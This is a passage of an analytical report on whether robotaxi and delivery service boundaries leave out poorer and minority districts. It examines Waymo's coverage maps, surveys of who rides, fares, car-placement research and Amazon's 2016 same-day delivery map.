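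This test is weak because Moulds did not calculate what share of each income group lived inside the line, and a comparison by eye gives a large, thinly populated tract more weight than a small, crowded one. The paper also names Pasadena as a served area, although the service reached no further east than Little Tokyo and Chinatown. It counts the Inland Empire among the places that Waymo ignored, but that region begins some 40 miles east of downtown, and no robotaxi company served anything that far out. The claim may still be correct, so it is worth checking against the published boundaries.

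According to Waymo's *Ride with us in the City of Angels*, its Los Angeles service area ran from Santa Monica to Echo Park and down to Inglewood. The only extension since then went down the coast. The announced districts do not include Boyle Heights or East Los Angeles, which lie across the river from downtown.

Waymo has served the edges of South Los Angeles since the beginning, but there is no sign of service in the poorer districts furthest from the Westside. In November 2024, the places it said it served included the University of Southern California, whose campus is in a low-income district at the northern edge of South Los Angeles. Inglewood, which borders South Los Angeles on the west, followed within months. Watts and Compton, further south and east, don't appear among the places named at any stage.

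Waymo's choice to expand south in October 2026 is more informative than the original map, because it had been permitted to charge fares in either direction since August 14. If Waymo now covers all of Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach and Torrance, it added about 250,000 people, by the 2020 census. Unincorporated East Los Angeles has about 119,000 people and Boyle Heights roughly 80,000, nearly as many in total. Both are much closer to downtown than Torrance is. East Los Angeles is also more than twice as densely populated as Torrance, more than nine in ten of its residents are Latino, and its median household income is below $75,000.

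Density should attract a robotaxi company because it shortens pickups. The streets of Boyle Heights don't look obviously harder to drive than those of downtown, where the cars already operate. Demand is therefore the most likely explanation. The Lyft study found fewer trips per rider in majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods, and the beach cities have visitors as well as residents with money to spend. Waymo might also have wanted to get closer to the airport, or had a depot that suited the coast. It has not explained why it expanded in that order, and nothing published indicates that race was a factor.

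A proper test would use the census-tract method from the first section to calculate the share of each group that the service covers. It would repeat the calculation at each stage, because the answer for Inglewood changed within six months. Moulds' pair of maps comes closest to this for Los Angeles. Vital City's national map marks each city with a single point and lists service boundaries among its omissions.

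### The Bay Area and Phoenix

By August 2024, Waymo was serving 55 square miles in and around San Francisco, more than the city's own 47 (Waymo, 2024). The service area covered the whole city, including Bayview–Hunters Point, a historically Black and poorer district in the south-east, so the people left out by address lived in the suburbs. In June 2025, according to Axios, Waymo extended service down the peninsula through South San Francisco, San Bruno, Millbrae and Burlingame, and enlarged its coverage of Palo Alto and Menlo Park.

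San José came next, beginning with the centre. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* lists the first areas as the large shopping districts of Santana Row and Westfield Valley Fair and three nearby neighbourhoods. In May 2026, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo expands driverless service deeper into South Bay*, the company added about 60 square miles, including Willow Glen, Vista Park, Campbell and wealthy Cupertino. East San José, where incomes are lower and most residents are Latino or Asian, was not among the places named. Plans for the East Bay, which includes Oakland and Berkeley, were still uncertain then.

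The pattern in the Bay Area is mixed. One of the country's most expensive cities received complete coverage, including its poor districts, while the places that waited longest include Oakland and some wealthy suburbs. In Los Angeles, the same company's boundary runs through the middle of the city and leaves out a district just across the river from one it serves.

Phoenix has the longest history, and it had Waymo's largest service area until the Bay Area overtook it in May 2026. Electrek (2024) reported 315 square miles in August 2024, and the estimate for April 2026 was the same, although Waymo had expanded from three cities to eleven in that time. The April figure may repeat the last one Waymo announced, but a large expansion would probably have made the news.

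### Permitted and served in California

In November 2025, the California DMV enlarged the area where Waymo is permitted to operate, which has since been far larger than the area where people can order a ride. Waymo is permitted in all nine Bay Area counties, which have about 7,000 square miles of land, but in May 2026 it served 330 square miles, less than 5% of the total. It served a much higher share of residents, because the service area included all of San Francisco and few people live in the region's hills. In Los Angeles, the service area stayed at about 120 square miles for almost a year after the DMV's approval.

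In San Diego, by contrast, permission was the last obstacle. On August 14, 2026, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to charge fares there. By September 2, Waymo was gradually admitting the public, and tens of thousands of people had already signed up. The 80% extension north to La Jolla followed within about two more months. The company must have finished nearly all of its local preparation before the decision.

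A gap between the area the DMV permits and the area served can therefore have more than one cause. In July 2026, a San Diego resident was waiting for further state approval. That November, a Boyle Heights resident was waiting for Waymo, since the state had already agreed. A comparison of only the two maps in July would have put both people in the same category, "permitted by the DMV but not served".

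### Does the record match Waymo's account of staged expansion?

Waymo says it tests cars with its own employees, then invites selected riders, and then opens to everyone and enlarges the area. In March 2024, it invited the first members of the public in Los Angeles, a week after it began testing without drivers in Austin (Waymo, 2024). When Los Angeles opened fully that November, it said that nearly 300,000 people had joined its waiting list and that it would expand steadily, as it had in San Francisco and Phoenix.

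Cities generally go through the stages in order. Los Angeles went from announcement to selected riders to the general public in 25 months, without skipping a stage. Newer cities go through the stages faster. Waymo announced in November 2025 that it would enter Tampa and began admitting the public there about nine months later, which supports its claim that the software now adapts to new places more quickly.

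Waymo's Los Angeles service area has grown unevenly. It expanded by about 16 square miles in August 2024, by roughly 10 over the following winter and spring, and by at least 30 in June 2025. It then did not grow for 16 months, while Waymo opened service in nine other cities, from Miami in January 2026 to Tampa in September. Part of the delay may have been legal, because the company could not charge fares in the newly permitted parts of Los Angeles until August 2026, and the extension to Torrance came ten weeks after that. But Waymo also chose to send cars and staff to new cities before extending its coverage of Los Angeles.

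Expanding in jumps makes operational sense. In August 2024 Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, named short wait times among the company's aims, and adding territory without adding cars lengthens waits, as Tesla's Austin service shows. By this reasoning, a person in East Los Angeles has to wait for service until Waymo has cars to spare, and Waymo can always send those cars to a new city first.

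Waymo's launches have also slipped, though not by much. In March 2024 it wrote that it would offer rides to the public in four cities that year, including Austin, but Austin's public service began in March 2025. In May 2026, Vital City listed eight US cities that Waymo had announced for that year: Washington, Las Vegas, Detroit, San Diego, Denver, Minneapolis, New Orleans and Tampa. Three had opened by early September. If the October count of 15 metropolitan areas is comparable with the earlier count of 14 cities, at most one more of the eight had opened by then, leaving at least four still to open with two months left in the year.

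### Freeways, snow, floods and airports

Some limits come from the driving itself, and for several years the clearest was freeways. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles stayed off them when paid service began in 2024, and in June 2025 only employees could take freeway rides, in a Bay Area test. Bay Area riders gained access later, and Waymo told KQED that it would match people with a freeway trip when that route was "meaningfully faster". Miami riders gained access to three expressways in April 2026. Waymo's Los Angeles page still says it is gradually rolling out freeway access, although its statement to the state lists freeways among the roads its cars are designed for.

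A ban on freeways makes distant addresses less useful, even if they are still within the service area. A 15-mile trip takes 36 minutes at an average of 25 mph and 18 minutes at 50 mph. People who live near the centre can do most things without a freeway, but those in outer districts often can't, and many people with lower incomes live there because rents are lower. Freeway access should therefore make it easier for companies to justify serving places like Torrance, about 20 miles from downtown Los Angeles. It would do the same for the cheaper outer suburbs to the east, if Waymo chose to go there.

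Snow has influenced which cities Waymo serves. The company does not operate driverless cars in California when there is widespread snow or ice on the road, and 13 of the 14 cities it served in September 2026 rarely get heavy snow. The exception, Denver, opened at the end of summer, so its first winter will show how often Waymo has to stop there and for how long. Waymo's plans for 2026 also included Minneapolis and Detroit, which suggests that it expects to overcome the problem.

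In 2026 Waymo recalled cars over how they handled flooding, and it paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of the weather. The company's published operating conditions for California include all rain but don't mention standing water, which is a separate hazard because it can remain after the rain stops and its depth is hard to judge from above. Flooding is more local than snow and tends to return to the same underpasses and low-lying streets. A company that avoided only those streets could cut off particular neighbourhoods, and in many American cities poorer people are more likely to live on low ground. A citywide pause is cruder but stops service for everyone, including riders with no other way home.

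When robotaxis don't serve an airport, the reason is mostly not technical. In 2024 InsideEVs attributed the exclusion of Los Angeles International from Waymo's service to the chaos of a busy airport, and thought that Waymo did not serve the Phoenix airport either. But Electrek had reported three months earlier that the Phoenix service included Sky Harbor, one of the country's busiest airports. Waymo later added San José's airport. By June 2025, according to Axios, it had mapped the roads around San Francisco International and was talking to local officials about serving it, so the remaining step there was an agreement.

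Residents can also lose robotaxi service for reasons unrelated to driving or demand. In June 2025 Waymo suspended service in downtown Los Angeles after protesters vandalised and burned several of its cars, and stopped serving parts of San Francisco during demonstrations there.

### Small towns and the countryside

Rural Americans are the largest group outside robotaxi service areas, and they live far from them. The 2020 census counted about 66 million rural residents, one in five Americans. It classifies areas with at least 5,000 residents or 2,000 homes as urban, so that count leaves out many small towns. Waymo serves roughly 1,650 square miles, less than 0.05% of the country's land, all in large metropolitan areas.

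Neither state law nor road type seems to be the main reason robotaxis operate in so few places. Vital City counts 28 states that permit driverless commercial service, but the 14 cities with service in September 2026 are in seven of them. Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota permit it and have none. Waymo lists rural roads among those its cars are designed to drive in California. Weak mobile signal is a technical obstacle in some places, but many small towns have good coverage.

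Fixed costs explain more. At the invented costs of the previous section, a company needs 500,000 trips a year to break even in a district. In a town of 5,000 people, that means 0.27 trips per resident per day, or one every three or four days. A district of 40,000 needs an eighth of that rate. A small town has fewer streets to map and would cost less to open, but even at a quarter of the cost, its residents would have to ride more often than those of the busy District A.

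Many rural trips also end in a different town, so a service area covering one small town would allow few of them. The cars would drive further empty between passengers, and most households already own a car. People who can't drive because of age or disability would gain most, but a small town has too few of them to cover the cost. Cheaper cars and faster mapping would lower the threshold, first for mid-sized cities, then for towns close to an existing depot, and last for isolated places.

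## Do lower-income people inside the line use and benefit from the service?

Several computer models predict that poorer people would gain most from robotaxis, but surveys and trip records up to late 2026 show lower-income people and neighbourhoods using them less. Much of the difference probably comes from price. The models assume cheap rides or leave out the fare, while Waymo's fares in San Francisco in early 2026 were higher than those of Uber and Lyft.

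### What the models predict

*Robo-Taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, Especially Among Low-Income Households* (Hyland and Ahmed, University of California, Irvine, 2023) simulated the commutes of a synthetic population of Southern California workers, made up of invented people whose characteristics together resemble those of the region's real population. Each worker has an income and a number of cars, so the researchers did not have to use neighbourhood averages to guess who benefits.

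Their measure of benefit, the logsum, turns better travel options into dollars. Each simulated worker chooses a workplace and a way of getting there. Every option *i* has a score V(i), which falls as the trip gets slower or more expensive. The value of all the options together is

(1/α) × ln Σ exp(V(i))

where α is the amount by which an extra dollar of cost lowers the score. The benefit of robotaxis is this value with them minus the value without them.

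Suppose a worker can commute only by bus, which scores −3, and a robotaxi with the same score becomes available. The sum doubles, so its logarithm rises by 0.69. A second worker has the same bus and also a car that scores −1. The robotaxi raises this worker's logarithm by only 0.11, because the car was already much better. If α is 0.2, the first worker gains about $3.50 per commute and the second about $0.56.

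Hyland and Ahmed estimate the benefit at around $500 a year for the average worker. Workers in households without a car gained much more than car owners, but their gains varied widely. Some people live without a car by choice, near good public transport, while others cannot afford one and live where bus service is poor. Low-income workers gained most on average, followed by middle-income and high-income workers. Hyland and Ahmed attribute this to their statistical model, in which low-income workers respond most strongly to changes in travel time and cost. Black and Hispanic workers gained more than white and Asian workers.

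In a simple model of this type, the gain equals −ln(1 − P) ÷ α, where P is the probability the worker chooses the robotaxi. In the example, the worker without a car chooses it half the time and the car owner about 11% of the time. The Irvine model is more complicated, but it also predicts large gains only for people who would often choose the service, so observed use is a fair test of the prediction.

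Hyland and Ahmed write that robotaxis improve access to jobs if they compete with existing options on time and cost, but their brief gives no fare and does not mention a service boundary. A geofence would rule out robotaxis for every job outside the line and every worker who lives outside it.

Rodier, Kaddoura and Chai (2022), in *How Can Automated Vehicles Increase Access to Marginalized Populations and Reduce Congestion*, did include a boundary. They simulated robotaxis in the Westside Cities, an area of western Los Angeles County that includes Santa Monica and Beverly Hills. Each simulated person starts with a day's trips, tries other routes, departure times and ways of travelling, and keeps the changes that save time or money. The simulation stops when the average result stabilizes.

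The simulated robotaxis carried passengers door to door only within the area, though people could also ride them to and from public transport there. A private ride cost $0.55 a mile with a $4 minimum, and a ride shared by up to four people cost $0.15 a mile with a $2 minimum. A five-mile private ride would cost $4, or $6.75 if the operator added the $4 to the mileage charge.

*Simulating the Effects of Shared Automated Vehicles and Benefits to Low-Income Communities* (Rodier, Chai and Kaddoura, 2022), a shorter brief on the same work, gives the change in benefits (savings of time and money) for each income group. It defines the low-income groups by the federal income limits for housing assistance, which depend on household size.

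| Income group | Robotaxis | Robotaxis and free public transport | Both, plus a tax on private car mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Middle and high | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Low | 11% | 11% | −15% |
| Very low | 22% | 31% | −27% |
| Extremely low | 394% | 1,139% | −1,028% |

The order of the groups is more useful than the figures in the bottom row. Percentages that large usually mean the starting value was close to zero, so the row does not show that the poorest travellers' lives became five times better. In the simulation, a dollar saved also counts for more the poorer the traveller is.

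In the simulation, robotaxis alone cut public transport use by about half, although free fares more than reversed this. The simulated buses keep running when passengers leave, but Rodier and colleagues warn that without large subsidies real agencies might reduce or end services. People who still needed the bus could then be worse off, especially if they lived outside the robotaxi area. The boundary also limits who gains. For example, a cleaner who lives in South Los Angeles and works in Santa Monica could take a robotaxi only from a bus stop inside the area to work.

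*Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (Ng, Raymer and colleagues, 2025) models a redesign of public transport in the Chicago region in which a planner, rather than a company, decides where driverless vehicles run. The planner can combine shared driverless vehicles with trains and buses, and the vehicles can take people to stations or all the way to their destinations. One version of the model minimises the total cost to travellers and operators, and the other gives priority to service in low-income areas.

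The study measures the share of the region's jobs that people in each zone can reach within 45 or 60 minutes, then divides it by the share they could reach by car. If people can reach 10% of jobs by public transport and 50% by car, the ratio is 0.2. Adding driverless vehicles generally narrowed the gaps between zones and between public transport and driving. Further spending on infrastructure narrowed them less. The vehicles helped especially in suburbs and parts of the city with poor public transport. Ng and colleagues conclude that the vehicles improve equity most when the planner makes equity an explicit goal.

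The job measure counts minutes, so a $2 ride and a $20 ride improve it equally. The planner also has no commercial reason to leave out a zone. A company that opened only profitable districts would probably leave out many of the low-density areas where the model shows the clearest improvement. Streetsblog SF's opinion article *AVs Can Do More Than Just Serve People* (2026) points out that public transport agencies are cutting low-density routes, early-morning services and links to stations because they cost too much to run. A small pilot in the Phoenix area has already put Waymo cars into a public transport service.

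*Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* (Alcala Kovalski, Freemark and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, modelled how robotaxis in Atlanta and Los Angeles would compare with private cars, human-driven ride-hailing and public transport, taking into account what riders could afford. In most scenarios, robotaxis meaningfully improved access to jobs and public amenities only if fares were less than half the usual level for human-driven ride-hailing. Even at the lowest assumed fares, people with low incomes were unlikely to be able to afford the extra access.

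This does not contradict the Westside result, because Rodier and colleagues assumed very low fares. The two studies differ mainly in what they count as a benefit. The simulation counts any quicker or cheaper trip as a gain for a low-income traveller, while the Urban Institute asks whether that person could pay for the trips that would open up new jobs.

### Who rides

San Francisco is the best place to test these predictions, because by August 2024 Waymo's service area included the whole city. Patrick Loa's *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* analyses monthly counts of robotaxi trips that started and ended in each census tract from September 2023 to August 2024. It combines these counts with OpenStreetMap street data, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and the Smart Location Database, a federal dataset on land use and transport.

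Tracts had more robotaxi trips if they were walkable, had many jobs and had a mix of homes, shops and offices. Trips were fewer in disadvantaged communities, which California designates as heavily burdened by pollution and poverty, and in "equity priority communities", a Bay Area designation based on the concentration of low-income residents and other groups. Loa also found that similar factors influenced demand for robotaxis and for human-driven ride-hailing.

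These trip counts do not show riders' incomes. Waymo did not open to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024, so for most of the period its riders had signed up and been let in. They may have been richer or more interested in technology than the city as a whole, so later data could show a smaller gap.

The similarity to human-driven ride-hailing suggests that much of the gap is not caused by the absence of a driver, but research on ride-hailing is mixed. A study of Chicago by Jesus Barajas and Anne Brown, described in Streetsblog SF's *Uber and Lyft Aren't Addressing Transit Deserts* (2020), found that the number of trips followed neighbourhood income most closely. Even after accounting for income, density and dependence on public transport, it found fewer trips where more people used buses. The Los Angeles Lyft study found more trips per rider in low-income neighbourhoods. Both findings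 can be true if few people there use the apps but those who do rely on them heavily.

The University of Southern California (USC) runs LABarometer, a survey panel of about 2,000 adults recruited from randomly selected addresses across Los Angeles County. USC surveys them in English and Spanish, lends tablets to those without internet access and weights the answers to match the county's adult population (Thomas and Sandlin, 2026, *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6*). The latest wave ran from February 20 to May 10, 2026, and 1,280 people took part.

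About 5% of respondents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). About 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft, down from 32% a year earlier. The survey's director, Kyla Thomas, wonders whether Waymo caused part of that fall, but the survey does not show that people switched.

Adults under 40 and people with a university degree were more likely to have used a robotaxi. The effect of education remained after the researchers accounted for household income. The Schaeffer Center does not give the share of each income group that rode. The sample of 1,280 included about 64 riders (5%), an average of 16 in each of four equal income groups, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

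The 5% also includes adults who live where Waymo doesn't operate. In Daily Trojan's *USC finds new trends in Waymo data* (2026), Thomas says Waymos are everywhere in Culver City, where she lives, but unavailable in other parts of the county. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* lists the San Fernando and San Gabriel valleys and Southeast Los Angeles among the areas without service. If a fifth of the county's adults lived inside the service area and made up four-fifths of the riders, 20% of the adults there would have ridden, which is much closer to the 28% who used Uber or Lyft.

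People who have tried a robotaxi may not use it often. Lorinc reports in *Western City*, a magazine for California's city governments, that Waymo had about a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing market and around 5% of Los Angeles County's in 2026. The USC survey had about one robotaxi user for every five or six Uber and Lyft users. If both figures are right, the average robotaxi user in Los Angeles used robotaxis much less often than the average Uber or Lyft user used those services, though people who first rode late in the survey year would account for part of the difference. Occasional use would not produce the commuting benefits in the Irvine model.

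The survey's results by race partly match the predictions. After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, non-Hispanic Black and non-Hispanic white residents were more likely than others to have used a robotaxi. An earlier University of California, Los Angeles study, summarised in Spotlight on Poverty's *Low-Income Communities Better Served by Ride-Hailing Apps than Taxis*, found that taxis were far more likely to cancel on Black and Hispanic riders. Robotaxis have no driver who could refuse a passenger, which could attract people whose taxis have cancelled on them. Hispanic residents would have the same reason to ride, but the survey did not find higher use among them. Waymo's boundary may explain this, since its published district lists omit some of the county's most heavily Latino areas.

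*America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala's national survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, found that about 7% had ever ridden in a self-driving car. The share was 12.6% among people in the highest-income households and 3.4% among those in the lowest. The gap by education was wider, at 18.1% of people with graduate degrees and 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree.

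Batur and Pendyala connect the income gap to fares and to the places where companies operate. Richer people also travel more, so they have more chances to try a robotaxi in another city. The survey counts residents of rural Ohio and San Francisco equally, so it cannot show how large the gap is among people who live inside a service area.

California's regulator publishes trip data by census tract, but the tracts listed probably include some where most residents could not order a ride. Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, a summary of the company's filings, lists 1,796 tracts for the last quarter of 2025. At about 4,000 people each, they would have roughly 7 million residents. Waymo then served fewer than 400 square miles in California, and that area could hold 7 million people only if all of it were as dense as San Francisco. Treating every listed tract as covered would overstate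 coverage and underestimate how much people inside the line use the service.

### Fares, phones, cards and ramps

Price is the most obvious barrier inside the line. *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (Axios, January 2026) reported on a comparison of San Francisco fares by Obi, an app that tracks ride-hailing prices. Tesla was cheapest, with an average fare of $8.17. Lyft averaged about $15, Uber about $17, and Waymo just under $20.

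A $20 Waymo fare is roughly an hour's pay at San Francisco's minimum wage. Someone who commuted both ways at that fare 250 days a year would spend about $10,000, a third of a $30,000 salary. At the $4 minimum in the Westside simulation, the same commute would cost $2,000 a year. The average benefit in the Irvine model, around $500 a year, would pay for about 25 Waymo rides at $20 each.

Tesla's fare was a little under half of Uber's and slightly over half of Lyft's, close to the level at which the Urban Institute found meaningful gains. But Tesla's customers waited longer, and the company had to pay a safety monitor in each car, so it may have been keeping fares low to win customers. If Tesla can keep fares that low without the monitor, the Westside simulation's assumptions would look more realistic, though the simulation's $4 fare is still half of Tesla's.

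Waiting is also a burden, and it affects people differently. A worker who has to clock in at 6 a.m. needs a car that reliably comes, while someone going to dinner can book early. Waymo's average wait is short, but waits can still be long in particular districts and at particular hours.

Customers also need a smartphone. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, says that anyone with a smartphone can hail a robotaxi in Waymo's cities, but that leaves out people who don't have one or whose prepaid data has run out. The USC panel includes people without internet access, so researchers could use it to measure how much this matters, but only by comparing those people with others inside the line.

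A customer also needs a way to pay through the app. About 4% of US households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the share was several times higher among the poorest. Cash would be difficult for a driverless car to accept, but a company could sell prepaid cards in shops.

The Jaguar cars that Waymo has used for years have no ramp, so a person who cannot leave their wheelchair cannot ride in one, whatever their income. Disabled people also have lower incomes on average, so for many the fare is a barrier too. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* says that companies in the regulator's pilot programmes must report how many people request wheelchair-accessible rides, how many get them, and how many do not because no suitable vehicle is available or the operator refuses. These counts would miss people who never ask because they expect to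 be refused.

### How dispatch can give covered districts worse service

People inside the same line who pay the same fare can wait different lengths of time. A robotaxi company decides where to position its empty cars, and if it minimises passengers' average wait, it may leave some districts without a car nearby.

*The Robotaxi Placement Problem* (2026), by Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, studies mathematically where a company should place its idle cars before riders appear. The company has *k* cars and expects *k* riders, but knows only how likely they are to appear in each place. Once they appear, it matches each rider to one car so that the total distance to all the pickups is as short as possible.

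In an invented example, five cars are waiting for five riders, each with a 90% chance of being in the centre and a 10% chance of being in an outer district 20 minutes away. If all five cars wait in the centre, the average wait is 2 minutes. Moving one car to the outer district raises the average to 2.7 minutes, because there is a 59% chance that nobody there will want a ride and the car will have to drive back. The average wait is therefore shortest when the outer district has no car, although its riders then wait 20 minutes while riders in the centre hardly wait at all.

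The best placement of cars depends on fleet size. With seven cars and seven riders, it has one car in the outer district. With 50 of each, it has five there, exactly the district's share of demand. Companies with small fleets are therefore more likely to neglect places at the edge, even if they don't mean to.

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that if the company places each car at random, in proportion to where it expects requests, the expected total distance is at most twice the minimum. In their tests on New York ride-hailing data, a refined version of this method came close to the results of a much slower calculation. In the five-car example, simple random placement would raise the average wait from 2 minutes to 2.6 and put at least one car in the outer district 41% of the time. Fairer placement can therefore lengthen the average wait only slightly.

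The paper does not discuss fairness or income. Under the method, a poor district in the centre of a city would get good service, but one where the company expects few requests would get worse service. Loa's results suggest that expected requests were low in disadvantaged tracts in San Francisco, and long waits there could reduce requests further.

The trip itself can also be slower from some places. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, simulated large fleets of driverless cars in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, using trips from real taxi records. They measured each trip's slowdown, which is its travel time divided by the time the shortest route would take on empty streets. A trip that would take 10 minutes on empty streets but takes 15 has a slowdown of 1.5.

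Trip length affects this number, since a two-minute delay adds 20% to a 10-minute trip but under 7% to a 30-minute one. Hu and colleagues therefore compared each trip with others of similar length, then averaged the remaining difference for each taxi zone. Neighbouring zones tended to have similar results, and the gaps between zones widened as the number of trips rose. A trip's starting point affected the result more than its destination did.

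They also tested a way to reduce the gaps. At regular intervals, their software finds the cars that have been delayed most and reroutes a limited number of them around recent congestion. This made the whole fleet faster and reduced the differences between zones, so in this case the company would not have to trade efficiency for fairness.

The study provides little evidence about present-day robotaxis, which share the road with far more human drivers, whose routes no company controls. By default, the simulation also starts every trip at once as a stress test, which creates more congestion than a normal day. The study has no income data, so the slowest zones could be wealthy business districts. A regulator could still apply the study's method to actual pickup and travel times to see whether people in poorer tracts wait longer than others for similar trips.

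### Supply, price or preference?

If people in a poorer district inside the line ride less, the company may be sending too few cars, the fare may be too high, or the residents may not want the service. Each explanation should produce different evidence.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Poorer districts have longer waits, and use rises when the company adds cars | Quoted waits and unfilled requests, by tract and hour |
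| Price | People check the fare and close the app, and use rises with discounts | Fares shown to people who did not book, and trials that give discounts at random |
| Preference | People with a cheap, quick ride available still choose something else | Surveys of residents inside the line, with their incomes and reasons |

Public data are weakest on supply. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips people requested in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker. That figure leaves out anyone who sees a 25-minute wait and takes the bus instead of requesting a trip. The rate could also be low in a few tracts even though it is high statewide. The regulator, CPUC, notes that companies can ask it to keep parts of their reports confidential, so its public files may not settle this.

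Preference probably explains much of the low use overall. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and few people at any income level would feel comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

It is less clear that preference explains the difference between rich and poor. Batur and Pendyala found that people with higher incomes were more comfortable with self-driving cars, but that having ridden in one mattered more than any other characteristic. Nearly 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. Some riders probably tried it because they were already comfortable. But if riding also reassures people, high fares would keep poorer people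 wary by preventing them from trying it.

Views on safety are also mixed. In the USC survey, 9% of residents considered robotaxis safe from accidents, compared with 12% for Uber and Lyft, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Women were more likely to feel safe from harassment in a robotaxi (21%) than in a car with a driver (13%), while men saw little difference. A woman who works late shifts might therefore prefer a robotaxi but take the bus because of the price.

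Current evidence favours price as the main explanation for the income gap inside the line. Waymo's fares were far above the level the Urban Institute thought necessary, and Loa found that demand for robotaxis resembled demand for human-driven ride-hailing, which is also expensive. Loa's finding is weaker evidence, because Uber and Lyft drivers may avoid the same districts that robotaxi companies neglect.

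A randomised trial would provide much better evidence. A city or company could offer half-price rides to randomly selected low-income residents inside the service area and compare them with similar residents who pay the full fare. If the discounted group took many more rides, price had been limiting their use. If not, researchers could check the waits the app showed them and ask whether they had a phone and a bank card, and whether they wanted to ride.

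The USC panel recruits people by address, so without a new experiment its researchers could identify the members who live inside Waymo's line and calculate use by income for them alone, combining several years of data to get enough riders. They could also compare the same members before and after the October 2026 expansion to Torrance and the beach cities, although these places are mostly well-off and would reveal little about the poorest residents.

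## What do delivery coverage maps show?

Waymo has not explained why its Los Angeles service reached Torrance before East Los Angeles. Amazon had to explain a similar gap in 2016, when reporters worked out who lived inside its same-day delivery area, and the company promised a new map within about two weeks. A second dispute, over slow deliveries in Washington, D.C., ended in a settlement in October 2026. Human drivers carried the packages in both cases. Drones and sidewalk robots are more like robotaxis, because some of their limits come from the machine itself.

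### How Bloomberg measured Amazon's map

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that includes fast delivery. It cost $99 a year in 2016, and Amazon presented the uniform price as a form of digital equality, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). In 2015 Amazon began offering members free same-day delivery on larger orders in 12 metropolitan areas, and by April 2016 the service covered 27.

In November 2015, Bloomberg's David Ingold and Spencer Soper were counting how many people Amazon's same-day delivery could reach, as part of a holiday shopping story, when Ingold noticed that it left out Chicago's South Side. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes what they did next. Amazon's website showed shoppers only whether their own ZIP code qualified, but the page's source code contained the whole list, so the Bloomberg team copied it.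 They took race figures for block groups, which are smaller than census tracts, from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and calculated how much of each block group lay inside Amazon's boundary. They then added up the results to find the share of each racial group that could get same-day delivery at home. This is the covered-share formula from the first section, applied to race instead of income.

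The survey's figures for a single small area are rough. For one in Chicago, it estimated 687 Black residents, with a margin of error of 389 either way. Such errors largely cancel out over hundreds of areas, so they cannot account for differences as large as those Bloomberg found. The method counts every resident, including people who would never have paid for Prime, so it measures coverage, not use.

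About 77.6 million people lived in the ZIP codes on Amazon's same-day delivery list, GeekWire reported. Bloomberg looked most closely at six cities. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a covered area. In Atlanta, 96% of white residents lived in one. In Chicago, the service reached about 2.2 million people but left out about half a million on the mostly Black South Side (Darrow, 2016, *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury*). In New York, Amazon covered all of Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island but not the Bronx or some majority-Black parts of Queens.

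Boston had the most unusual map. Amazon excluded only the three ZIP codes that make up Roxbury, a central neighbourhood whose population was about 59% Black and 15% white, and served every ZIP code bordering it.

### Amazon's reasons and the objection to them

Amazon said race played no part in the map, and Bloomberg found no evidence that it had. The company said it considered how many Prime members lived in an area, how far the area was from a warehouse, and whether a delivery partner could serve it. A spokesman quoted in GeekWire added that carriers had to be able to deliver until 9 p.m. every day, including Sundays.

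Boston provides evidence for and against this explanation. *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (2016) reports that Amazon served Mattapan, which was 85% African American, so the company was not simply avoiding Black neighbourhoods. But it did not serve Roxbury, which Amazon vice president Craig Berman called an "anomaly". Distance from a warehouse cannot explain why Amazon left out one neighbourhood in the middle of a city it served. Membership and carriers remain possible explanations, but outsiders could not check either because Amazon refused to tell Bloomberg where its members and warehouses were.

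The main objection is that even if Amazon's account is accurate, the demographics behind the company's data are not racially neutral. The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* makes this argument and adds that Amazon never asked why its members lived where they did. A $99 fee is easier to pay on a higher income, and in segregated cities income differs sharply between mostly white and mostly Black districts, partly because of redlining, the historical marking of districts as bad credit risks. Choosing delivery areas by where members live therefore reflects that history.

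A cutoff like the one between the hypothetical Districts A and B would give one district fast delivery and the other none, even though their Prime membership rates differ only modestly. The gap could also last, because people in an unserved ZIP code don't have fast delivery as a reason to join Prime. Amazon published no such cutoff and may have weighed its factors more loosely.

I find the objection convincing as an account of how the map came about.

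 Whether a neutral rule with such a result breaks the law is a separate question, one of disparate impact.

### Fifteen days in 2016

Before the story appeared, Berman told Bloomberg that same-day delivery would eventually reach every ZIP code in the cities that had it, but gave no timetable. *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* (2018) quotes the passage in which he said, "We'll get there." Since Bloomberg first contacted Amazon that February, the company had announced same-day delivery in 12 more cities but had not extended it to the excluded majority-Black ZIP codes in its existing ones.

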